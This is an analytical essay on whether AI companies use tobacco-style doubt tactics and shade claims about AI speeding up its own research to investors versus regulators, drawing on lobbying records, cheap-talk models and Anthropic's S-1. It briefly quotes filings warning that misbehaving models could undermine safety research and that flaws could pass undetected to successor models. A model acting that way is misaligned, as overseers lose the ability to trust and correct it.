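Like the tobacco industry's lawyers, Google has vetted scientific papers before publication. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company's legal, policy and public relations teams had to review its researchers' papers on "sensitive topics", including bias in Google's services. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) recounts that reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid showing Google's technology in a bad light, and that a senior manager told researchers on another study to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Readers of the finished papers could not have known about this selective reporting.

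The accusations against Meta are more serious. In 2025 several whistleblowers said that managers and lawyers had stopped research that pointed to harm to children. One said a manager had told them to "swallow that ick" when they were uneasy about instructions to avoid producing evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Another, Jason Sattizahn, said that Meta had told its researchers how to write reports to limit the company's risk. Meta denies suppressing such research. If the whistleblowers are right, Meta was avoiding knowledge that it would have had to act on or hide, a form of misconduct that the three-part test does not cover.

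Meta has also promoted favourable research too strongly. It gave a group of outside researchers special access to its election data, and one of the resulting studies led to headlines suggesting that Facebook's algorithm does not drive political polarisation. The researchers had warned against reading the results so broadly.

Jones and Sunderland also quote Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, who told Congress in 2020, "We took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook." They present this as an admission about the industry's political tactics, but Kendall was talking about making Facebook addictive. That is closer to how cigarette makers used nicotine than to how they disputed the science.

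In December 2025, *Wired* reported that at least two of OpenAI's economic researchers had left, and that people close to the team thought the company had grown reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. One of the researchers who left, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should take responsibility for the effects of its technology and not only publish research on the problems. A spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work. The reports describe a change in what OpenAI was willing to publish, and no finding that it buried has come to light.

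OpenAI has also used the courts against critics. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plans to become a more conventional business, it sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about a California bill. Kwon answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups. That may explain questions about Musk, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about the bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

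The tobacco companies went further. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with members of Congress on a clause to cut off federal research money for Glantz, the professor who received the leaked papers. A subpoena can intimidate a small organisation and cost it a lot in legal fees, but it doesn't stop a scientist from doing the research.

### Counting attempts at influence

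Companies can also influence regulation without disputing any research. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, based partly on earlier work on tobacco, oil and drug companies, and searched 100 news articles for examples of AI companies using them.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
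| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking company jobs or owning shares in companies |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting industry standards, organising small firms against a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misinterpreting laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Discourse and epistemic influence | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down risks |

The researchers chose 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built in a private discussion forum. They took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article separately and listed the mechanisms they saw. Their lists matched completely for 21 articles and did not overlap at all for 35. They then discussed every difference until they agreed on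 a final list.

The researchers counted 249 instances, 79 in the smaller set and 170 in the Reuters articles. The most common categories were elusion of law and discourse and epistemic influence, meaning attempts to shape knowledge and public debate. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 of the 100 articles and misinterpreted them in 14, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 articles, someone gave what the researchers considered a justification for capture. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Others appealed to the national interest or to economic competitiveness.

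Averaging the two sets hides a large difference between them. Birhane and colleagues collected the smaller set because its articles concerned regulation and capture, and they found lobbying in 40 percent of those articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 percent of the smaller set and 5 percent of the Reuters set. The Reuters articles are a better guide to ordinary news, and 64 of the 75 still contained at least one mechanism. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025, perhaps because companies had increased their efforts or because Reuters was covering them differently.

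Birhane and colleagues describe their work as interpretive and say it does not measure the extent or causes of capture. One of the researchers says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The sample of news reports may also leave out successful private meetings. The first author's laboratory takes money from foundations such as Luminate, so concerns about the funding effect apply to this study too.

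The total is also a poor measure of manufactured doubt, because it includes a copyright dispute and a former minister's new job. Of the mechanisms listed, playing down risks and relying on unsound studies are the closest to what the tobacco research committee did. The list also includes exaggerating what AI can do, which a company trying to hide a danger might avoid.

### Laws and political money

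AI companies have taken different positions on particular laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta said the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for others to use and modify. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made some of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

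In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so it is the sort of rule Casper and colleagues favour because it produces evidence. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it after Newsom signed it.

Several companies want a single federal standard to override state laws. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for this in March 2025. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, which mainly told federal officials to challenge state laws in court and to use funding to pressure states. Birhane and colleagues write that the order banned such laws,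 but a president can't repeal a state's statutes. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules, but if Congress overrides the state laws without passing one of its own, developers will have almost no rules to follow.

The companies and their executives also spend heavily on politics. According to Jones and Sunderland, the technology industry spent $50 million lobbying Congress in the third quarter of 2025. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for advanced models. Meta set up its own political funds. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates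 who want stronger safeguards.

Birhane and colleagues wrongly count Zuckerberg among the founders of the Brockman fund. They also say that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million to Trump's campaign, but the money went to his inauguration, and Apple's share came from its chief executive, Tim Cook.

These disputes are mostly about who should make the rules and who should pay when something goes wrong. An opponent of SB 1047 could accept every finding about the dangers of AI and still think the bill was badly written. AI companies may well exaggerate what a law would cost them, as oil companies did over the Kyoto Protocol, but showing that they were dishonest would require seeing their private estimates.

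### Applying the three-part test

Organised spending is the best-documented part of the test. AI companies pay for lobbyists, university research and political campaigns, and they have far more money than the cigarette makers had in 1954. But most of the recorded spending goes toward supporting a position on a law or building a general reputation for responsibility. To meet the test, a company would have to pay to cast doubt on a particular finding, as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee did with the link between smoking and lung cancer.

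AI companies have publicly denied harm less consistently than tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. Google's reviewers softened papers and Meta overstated a favourable study, and both companies dispute many accusations about their older products. But all four main developers have said publicly that advanced AI carries serious risks. A company can still understate a risk it admits, though that is harder to prove than the cigarette makers' denials.

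There is very little evidence that AI companies privately accepted findings of harm that they publicly denied. The whistleblowers' claims about Meta come closest, and they concern children and virtual reality. The changes to Google's papers show that its reviewers knew the researchers had reached less flattering conclusions. Former OpenAI staff describe reluctance to publish, but not a specific result that the company accepted and then denied. There is no documented case of this kind at Anthropic, though it is a young company whose internal papers have hardly been examined in court.

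On the public record, therefore, no AI company meets all three parts. Meta comes closest, but on a question other than advanced AI. Internal documents could change this conclusion, but companies have a reason to put little in writing. Casper and colleagues quote guidance from a legal website warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Unless the law requires developers to record such concerns, the safest course for a manager is to tell engineers to raise them by phone.

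## Why are AI companies' incentives different?

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development may raise the value of an AI company's shares and help it hire good researchers, but it may also lead officials to restrict the company.

Suppose *r* is the strength of a company's claim about how much AI is speeding up its research, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (enormously). Each unit of strength earns the company *a* from investors and recruits and costs it *b* in expected regulation. If everyone hears the same claim, the company gains

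*ar* − *br* = (*a* − *b*)*r*

Whatever the truth is, the company does best by claiming 1 when *a* exceeds *b* and 0 when *b* exceeds *a*. A cigarette maker loses on both terms by admitting harm, so its best claim is always 0.

If the company can tell each audience something different, it claims 1 to investors and 0 to regulators, and gains *a*. The table compares the two situations with made-up numbers.

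| *a* | *b* | Best single claim | Gain from it | Gain from telling each audience something different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Telling each audience a different story increases a company's gain by the smaller of *a* and *b*. This increase is small for a company that hardly fears regulation and largest for one that depends heavily on both audiences. If new rules would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, *b* could be negative, and the company would have reason to exaggerate to everyone.

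The company's claims in this model don't depend on the truth, because nobody punishes it for being wrong. Suppose instead that the true speed-up is *t*, and a claim of *r* brings an extra penalty of *k*(*r* − *t*)²/2 from lawsuits and lost trust. The company's best single claim is then *t* + (*a* − *b*)/*k*. If *t* is 0.5, *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *k* is 2, it would claim 0.55 in public. In private, it would claim 0.65 to investors and 0.4 to regulators. If *a* and *b* were equal, it would tell the truth in public but still mislead each audience in private.

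### When both audiences are listening

Investors know that every founder wants their money, so they may ignore a claim that any founder would make. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when listeners have reason to believe such claims. They use "cheap talk" to mean claims that take no money or effort to make, that nobody can verify and that don't bind the speaker.

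In their model, the speaker knows which of two states of the world is true. Two listeners don't know, and each must choose between two actions, one suited to each state. For an AI company, the states could be "fast" (AI is greatly speeding up research) and "slow" (it isn't). Investors want to put in a lot of money only if the true state is fast, and regulators want strict rules only if it is fast. The company wants the money and no strict rules in either state. In private it would tell every investor "fast" and every regulator "slow", so neither group could learn anything from what it said.

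A company's public statements can be more honest than its private ones because investors and regulators hear the same claim. If the company says AI progress is fast, it gets both the investment and the strict rules, and if it says progress is slow, it gets neither. It will tell the truth in both cases only if the investment is worth at least as much as the rules cost when progress is fast, and no more than they cost when progress is slow.

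| Value of investment and cost of rules if fast | Value of investment and cost of rules if slow | What the company does in public |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Tells the truth |
| 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | Always claims "fast" |
| 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 | Always claims "slow" |

Farrell and Gibbons call the case in the top row mutual discipline. Their example is a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is rich and a trade union to think it is poor. Neither audience would believe the company in private, but both may believe what it says in front of the other.

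It's unclear whether AI companies are in the top row. A company whose AI really is speeding up research can probably make better use of new money, which favours honesty. But strict rules may also hurt that company the most, since it has more for them to restrict, and this could tempt it to claim "slow". If the stakes are the same in both states, public statements are honest only when *a* and *b* happen to be equal.

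Public statements can also be less honest than private ones, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. People write less candid letters of recommendation if the subject will read them, and heads of state might stop negotiating seriously if they had to do it in public. Similarly, an AI company that wanted government help to guard a dangerous model might describe the danger frankly to a security agency but not in front of its customers. Farrell and Gibbons's first proposition is that a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together. If the speaker would be honest with only one of them, the result depends on which relationship matters more. For example, a company may want to be frank with its investors but scare off a potential competitor. The competitor can learn something from the company's public statements if the company cares more about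 its investors, but if it cares more about the competitor, even investors can't trust those statements.

### The value of saying nothing

Sometimes the speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If each candidate would rather wait than miss the promotion, both will stay as long as the boss doesn't reveal who will get it.

An AI company could gain by staying vague about how fast AI is progressing, whatever the truth is. Suppose an investor stands to gain four dollars if progress is fast and lose one if it is slow. She will invest if she thinks the chance of fast progress is more than one in five. Suppose also that a regulator thinks needless rules would do more damage than a delay, and will act only if the chance is above seven in ten. If both put the chance at one half, the investor invests and the regulator waits, which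 is what the company wants. Convincing them that progress is fast would lead the regulator to act, and convincing them that it is slow would drive away the investor.

This is the closest the model comes to manufactured doubt, although the company only has to leave uncertainty unresolved, without paying anyone to spread it. The company would also gain by persuading officials to demand more proof, because if the regulator waits for a nine in ten chance before acting, vagueness works over a wider range of beliefs.

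Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested this kind of situation in a laboratory, with one person sending messages to one or more others. Listeners learned more in games where theory predicted that honest messages were possible, and adding another audience changed how the sender and the original listener communicated. That supports the basic logic, but the volunteers had much less at stake than a company does.

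### What company accounts show

Financial reports provide better evidence from real companies, since investors, tax officials and regulators all read them. Farrell and Gibbons mention a puzzle from the 1970s, when high inflation meant many American companies could have cut their taxes by changing how they valued their inventory. Many were reluctant, perhaps because the change would also have lowered the profits they reported to shareholders.

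Managers can raise or lower reported profits without inventing sales, because profits include accruals, which are adjustments for things like goods that customers haven't paid for yet. Some accruals are estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Researchers calculate the accruals that a company's sales would normally lead to and treat a large difference from the reported accruals as a sign that managers shaded the profits.

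*Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) studied American companies seeking protection from foreign competition. The US International Trade Commission decided whether to recommend help, and companies had a better case if imports seemed to be hurting them. Jones found that managers made accounting adjustments that lowered their reported profits, especially in the year the commission completed its investigation.

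Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found the same among European Union companies that asked for tariffs on unfairly cheap imports. The companies understated their profits more when their accounts directly affected the size of the tariff. They understated them less when they were also raising money from investors or lenders, as we would expect from the two-audience problem.

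Welker described the study's preliminary results in an interview, QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. Profits were unusually high in the years officials used as a baseline and unusually low in the years of supposed injury. The two differences added up to about 2 percent of the companies' assets. Publicly traded companies adjusted their profits down less than private ones, presumably because they didn't want their share price to fall. Governments review such tariffs after five years to see whether they are helping, and Welker said companies then adjusted their profits up. This reversal is hard to explain as an error in the researchers' estimates of normal accruals, unless the error also changed direction when the companies' interests did.

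The evidence on companies selling shares is more disputed. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, sorted newly listed companies by how much their accruals had raised profits in the year they went public. Over the next three years, shares in the top quarter returned about 20 percent less than shares in the bottom quarter. *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998) found similarly poor returns for listed companies that raised their reported profits before selling more shares. These results suggest that buyers had paid too much, but they don't prove that managers meant to mislead anyone, as the researchers acknowledge about the first study. Some managers may just have been too optimistic.

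*When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?* (Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues, 2017) examined quarterly figures for companies that went public between 1990 and 2013 and found no sign that they inflated profits before the IPO. Profits were unusually high about six months later, when the original shareholders were first allowed to sell. This effect appeared only where the researchers expected heavy selling, and it was strongest in companies with few analysts following them and a low risk of lawsuits.

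Intense scrutiny of the sale documents may explain why companies are more careful before a share sale. If AI companies behave similarly, their S-1s may be among their more reliable documents, and their interviews and announcements in the following months may be less reliable. The accounting studies also suggest that a developer would be most tempted to skew a measurement that directly triggers a rule or a costly safeguard, such as a test for a capability threshold. A company has more room to skew its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research than to skew its accounts, because such estimates usually lack auditors and agreed definitions.

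### New York's case against Exxon

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil for allegedly telling shareholders that it used one hypothetical price on carbon emissions while using a different one for its own decisions, according to E&E News' *N.Y. loses ‘round one,’ but fight against Big Oil isn’t over*.

ExxonMobil did use two figures for the cost of carbon emissions. To forecast world demand for oil, one team assumed that future climate policies would work like a charge on carbon dioxide, rising to about $60 a ton in rich countries by 2030 and $80 by 2040. The company published this figure and called it the proxy cost. Another team estimated the greenhouse gas charges on particular projects, which were generally lower. Alberta, Canada, for instance, taxed only part of a project's emissions, so planners there used the local rate for 2015 to 2017.

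In late 2013, shareholders asked ExxonMobil how it was preparing for climate policy. The company published two reports in March 2014, and in return shareholders withdrew two proposals. It wrote that it required its businesses to include greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate" when they asked for investment. New York State argued that readers would take this to mean the published proxy cost. Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, told shareholders in 2016 that the "price of carbon gets put into all of our economic models".

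In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, brought under New York's securities law, the Martin Act, the state had to show that ExxonMobil's statements were misleading on a point that a reasonable investor would have considered important. It did not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any investor had relied on the statements. In December 2019 the judge ruled that the state had shown neither that the statements were misleading nor that they were important to a reasonable investor (Ostrager, 2019).

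Ostrager found that the company had disclosed both costs by 2014 and that they served different purposes. No investor testified to having been misled, although the state had promised such witnesses. The share price did not rise the day after the reports came out. The only analyst who testified for the state, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, hadn't read the reports for about a year and remembered learning nothing new from them. Ostrager also thought that no reasonable investor would make decisions based on guesses about costs 20 or 30 years away.

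The state's expert witnesses did not help its case. One claimed that the share price fell when the truth emerged, and pointed to three announcements of investigations or legal action. Only one, a January 2016 news report, coincided with a statistically significant fall, and ExxonMobil's expert pointed out that the report was about climate science, not carbon costs. Another state expert put the higher proxy cost into 27 of the company's project models, then admitted that he didn't understand some of them. Even with his changes, all the projects still made money before future cash flows were discounted.

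A weak point in the ruling is that Reed had once written that Exxon placed the proxy cost "on all its future developments", which is close to the misunderstanding the state accused the company of creating. Ostrager replied in a footnote that this should not have affected Reed's overall view of the shares. He also noted that his decision did not excuse the company from responsibility for contributing to climate change.

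Investors would probably care more about AI R&D automation than about carbon costs in 2040, because it could affect a developer's products within a year or two. It might therefore be easier to prove that a false claim about it was important to investors. But courts tend to treat general or tentative statements as too vague for investors to rely on, which gives companies another reason to be vague. A company that hasn't yet listed its shares also has no daily share price to show how investors reacted. The attorney general lost the case against ExxonMobil even after a three-and-a-half-year investigation and with millions of pages of the company's documents.

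### What each kind of company would play up or down

AI companies earn money in different ways, so *a* and *b* differ among them. The predictions in the table come from those differences, not from what any company has said.

| Kind of company | Would play up | Would play down |
|---|---|---|
| Developers raising capital, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Speed of progress and the share of research that AI does, when speaking to investors and recruits | The same evidence, when a particular rule would depend on it |
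| Diversified companies, such as Google and Meta | Useful products and better advertising | Signs that AI needs special rules, and harms from existing services |
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia | The computing power that further progress will need | Dangers that could justify limits on sales, and signs that research could advance with fewer chips |
| Investors in AI companies | Future profits and the progress of companies they own | The risks of advanced AI, and the need for new laws |
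| Developers that release open models | How close their models come to the best closed ones | The extra danger from letting anyone download and change a model |

The two-audience problem is strongest for developers that need outside money. Their value depends mostly on what they might build later, so both *a* and *b* are large. We would expect them to be boldest just before raising money and most cautious when a legislature is about to set a threshold that would apply to them.

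Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue. They have less need to convince investors that AI is improving itself, and broad AI rules could affect their older businesses, so *b* is large compared with *a*. Both still have to persuade shareholders that their AI spending is worthwhile, and their incentives may become more like those of OpenAI and Anthropic as that spending grows.

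Chip makers have a different interest in evidence that AI speeds up research. If it does so by running more experiments, demand for chips rises. If it does so by finding cheaper ways to train models, chip makers might sell fewer chips. They would therefore prefer the first explanation, even if both were true. Governments can also restrict chip exports on security grounds, which gives chip makers a reason to doubt claims that AI is dangerous.

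Investors want to sell their shares for more than they paid, and they don't have to answer for a developer's safety claims, so they might be expected to oppose new rules. Andreessen Horowitz, whose partner Martin Casado argued for relying on existing rules, fits that prediction so far. A fund that owns shares in a safety-minded developer might instead favour rules that the developer could meet more easily than its competitors.

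A rule against releasing dangerous models could end an open-model developer's business, while closed developers would only have to add safeguards. Meta opposed SB 1047 on similar grounds, saying the bill would discourage open release, so it belongs with the open developers as well as with Google. Outsiders can download an open model and test it, so its developer can't easily tell investors and regulators different things about its abilities.

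These predictions fail if a company gives both audiences the same estimate even when doing so is against its interests. A developer would contradict the simple model if it told a legislature, just before a vote to restrict its AI, that the AI was rapidly speeding up research. But it might also be trying to win rules that hurt its rivals, so a single example wouldn't be enough to reject the model.

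### What limits shading

Securities liability makes false claims to investors more expensive, but it also encourages companies to list anything that might go wrong, because a shareholder who has read a warning will find it harder to sue. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page S-1 is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said that long lists of risks are common in such filings. David Hsu of the Wharton School was more struck by the company asking investors to fund a race while admitting that the technology could outpace safety. Liability does much less to stop a company from understating its progress to regulators, since investors who bought at a lower price as a result have little reason to sue.

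Staff who leave can contradict their employers, as former researchers at Meta and OpenAI have done. A company that gives investors one figure and regulators another has to rely on everyone who knows both figures to keep quiet. But many employees own shares that would lose value if they spoke out. The speed-up from AI is also hard to measure, so a former employee may know only that colleagues disagreed about it.

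AI companies have good reason to expose a rival that exaggerates its progress to investors, because they compete for the same money and customers. They have less reason to expose one that understates its progress to regulators, because strict rules would probably apply to them as well. Godsell and colleagues found that companies understated their profits less when more companies had joined the request for a tariff, perhaps because each hoped the others would do it. AI companies might likewise leave it to competitors to argue that the industry needs no rules.

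A reputation for honesty may also help a company that will need to raise more money later. In the first study by Teoh and colleagues, 170 of about 412 companies with the most conservative accounts later sold more shares, compared with 152 of a similar number with the most aggressive accounts. The difference is small, and the conservative companies may have been better businesses for other reasons.

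Many people in AI companies also sincerely believe what they say. Someone who joined a developer because she expected an intelligence explosion isn't slanting the evidence when she tells investors that it is coming. Even if she is wrong, she isn't manufacturing doubt by the three-part test. Sincerity doesn't remove the bias, though, because investors prefer to fund confident founders, much as industry grants went to scientists whose methods already suited the sponsor. A sincere manager should still give investors and regulators the same estimate on the same day, even if one of them will dislike it.

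## What do AI companies tell investors and regulators about AI speeding up its own development?

All four main developers have said that AI speeds up their own work, but they measure different things. Google reports how much of its code AI writes, and OpenAI reports what research its agents can do. Anthropic has published figures for both, and estimates of how much faster its models are improving. In 2026 its figures ranged from 45 times as much code per engineer to progress that was less than twice as fast.

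Most of the available evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published the most and went public in November 2026, so readers can compare its S-1 with its safety reports. OpenAI has no public prospectus. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Critics can find more faults in Anthropic's statements because it has disclosed more, so a longer list of inconsistencies doesn't show that it has behaved worse than other companies.

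### What Anthropic published before its prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three days later, as the Miami Herald noted, it published its fullest account of AI R&D automation, *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

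Favaro and Clark called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without people, was not yet possible and not inevitable. Clark had been bolder a month earlier, when he saw a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

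At about the same time, the independent writer Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic's Mythos model had done unusually well, but he thought this might be due to a one-off increase in the computing power used to train it.

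In August Anthropic wrote in a risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In September it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

Days later, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

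A twofold speed-up matters because it is a capability threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous abilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings the progress that would have taken two years at the baseline rate.

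To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues. It distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

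### Why 26 percent need not mean twice as fast

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 26 days' worth of the work and finishes it instantly. If the rest of the work is unchanged, the project now takes 74 days, and the whole goes 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. More generally, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

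| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Speed-up if AI takes a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |

A company could therefore truthfully report that AI leads a quarter of its research and that it has not doubled its pace. The figure of 1.35 rests on four assumptions:

- The 26 percent measures the time that people would have needed for the work, rather than the number of tasks.
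- People spend no time checking what the AI has done.
- AI doesn't speed up the other 74 percent.
- The steps follow one another, and nobody waits for computers.

Changing these assumptions can make the answer much higher or lower. If half of the project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI leads 26 percent of the rest, it leads only 13 percent of the total and the speed-up falls to 1.15. But researchers also use AI as an assistant on work they lead themselves. If it made them 1.4 times as fast on the remaining 74 percent, the whole project would go about 1.9 times as fast (1.4/0.74). So an outsider can't tell from the 26 percent whether Anthropic is near its threshold.

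By the same arithmetic, a very high share of AI-written code may not speed up research much. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of research time and AI does 90 percent of that work instantly. AI has then taken over 27 percent of the total, and research goes about 1.37 times as fast.

The calculation also measures how fast a fixed amount of work gets done. Models improve at twice the pace only if that work was limiting their progress.

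### The prospectus and its amendments

In its S-1 of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that Claude had written more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that its average engineer had contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the three months to 30 September as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code went into use without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledged that several of its operating figures came from internal systems and that no third party had verified them.

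The 45-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the eightfold one from June, which was for the second quarter of 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether each engineer's output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter or Anthropic changed what it counted or the baseline it used. Anthropic itself warned in June that a much smaller increase overstated the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also told investors about "closing the loop", its term for using each version of Claude to help build the next. Claude helps run experiments, prepare training data, test models and write code, and Anthropic says this reduces the computing power it needs to train and run its models. It describes the process as one of the biggest structural advantages a developer can have. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls closing the loop the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its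 rivals if it doesn't succeed.

Anthropic presented automated AI development to investors as an advantage, but the risk section of its filing also described it as a hazard. The company warned that AI might improve its models faster than the company could develop safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A flaw in one model could pass to its successors, which Anthropic wrote would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reported. Claude also does a growing part of Anthropic's safety research, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misbehaving models "could undermine that work".

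Anthropic then changed its account of the threshold twice in two weeks. In October it wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time and "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also said it didn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

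On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, a judgment based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was still assessing the data. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling.

The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. But he found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the same filing, Anthropic gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*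 (2026). Prospective shareholders were more likely to learn about the threshold than people who followed only the company's safety announcements.

On 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei asked Congress for a legal limit on how fast developers may use new models to build better ones. He wrote that AI can't yet build its successors without human involvement, but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic had begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no safety incident had forced it to.

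Amodei told lawmakers that progress was fast and asked them to restrict it, which is hard to reconcile with a company telling investors that progress is fast and regulators that it is slow. The restrictions would also apply to his rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost, quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that established companies get to write such rules and shut others out. The request was also easier to make because Anthropic had already raised its money.

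### OpenAI, Google and Meta

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports.

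OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets different thresholds for AI self-improvement from Anthropic's. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

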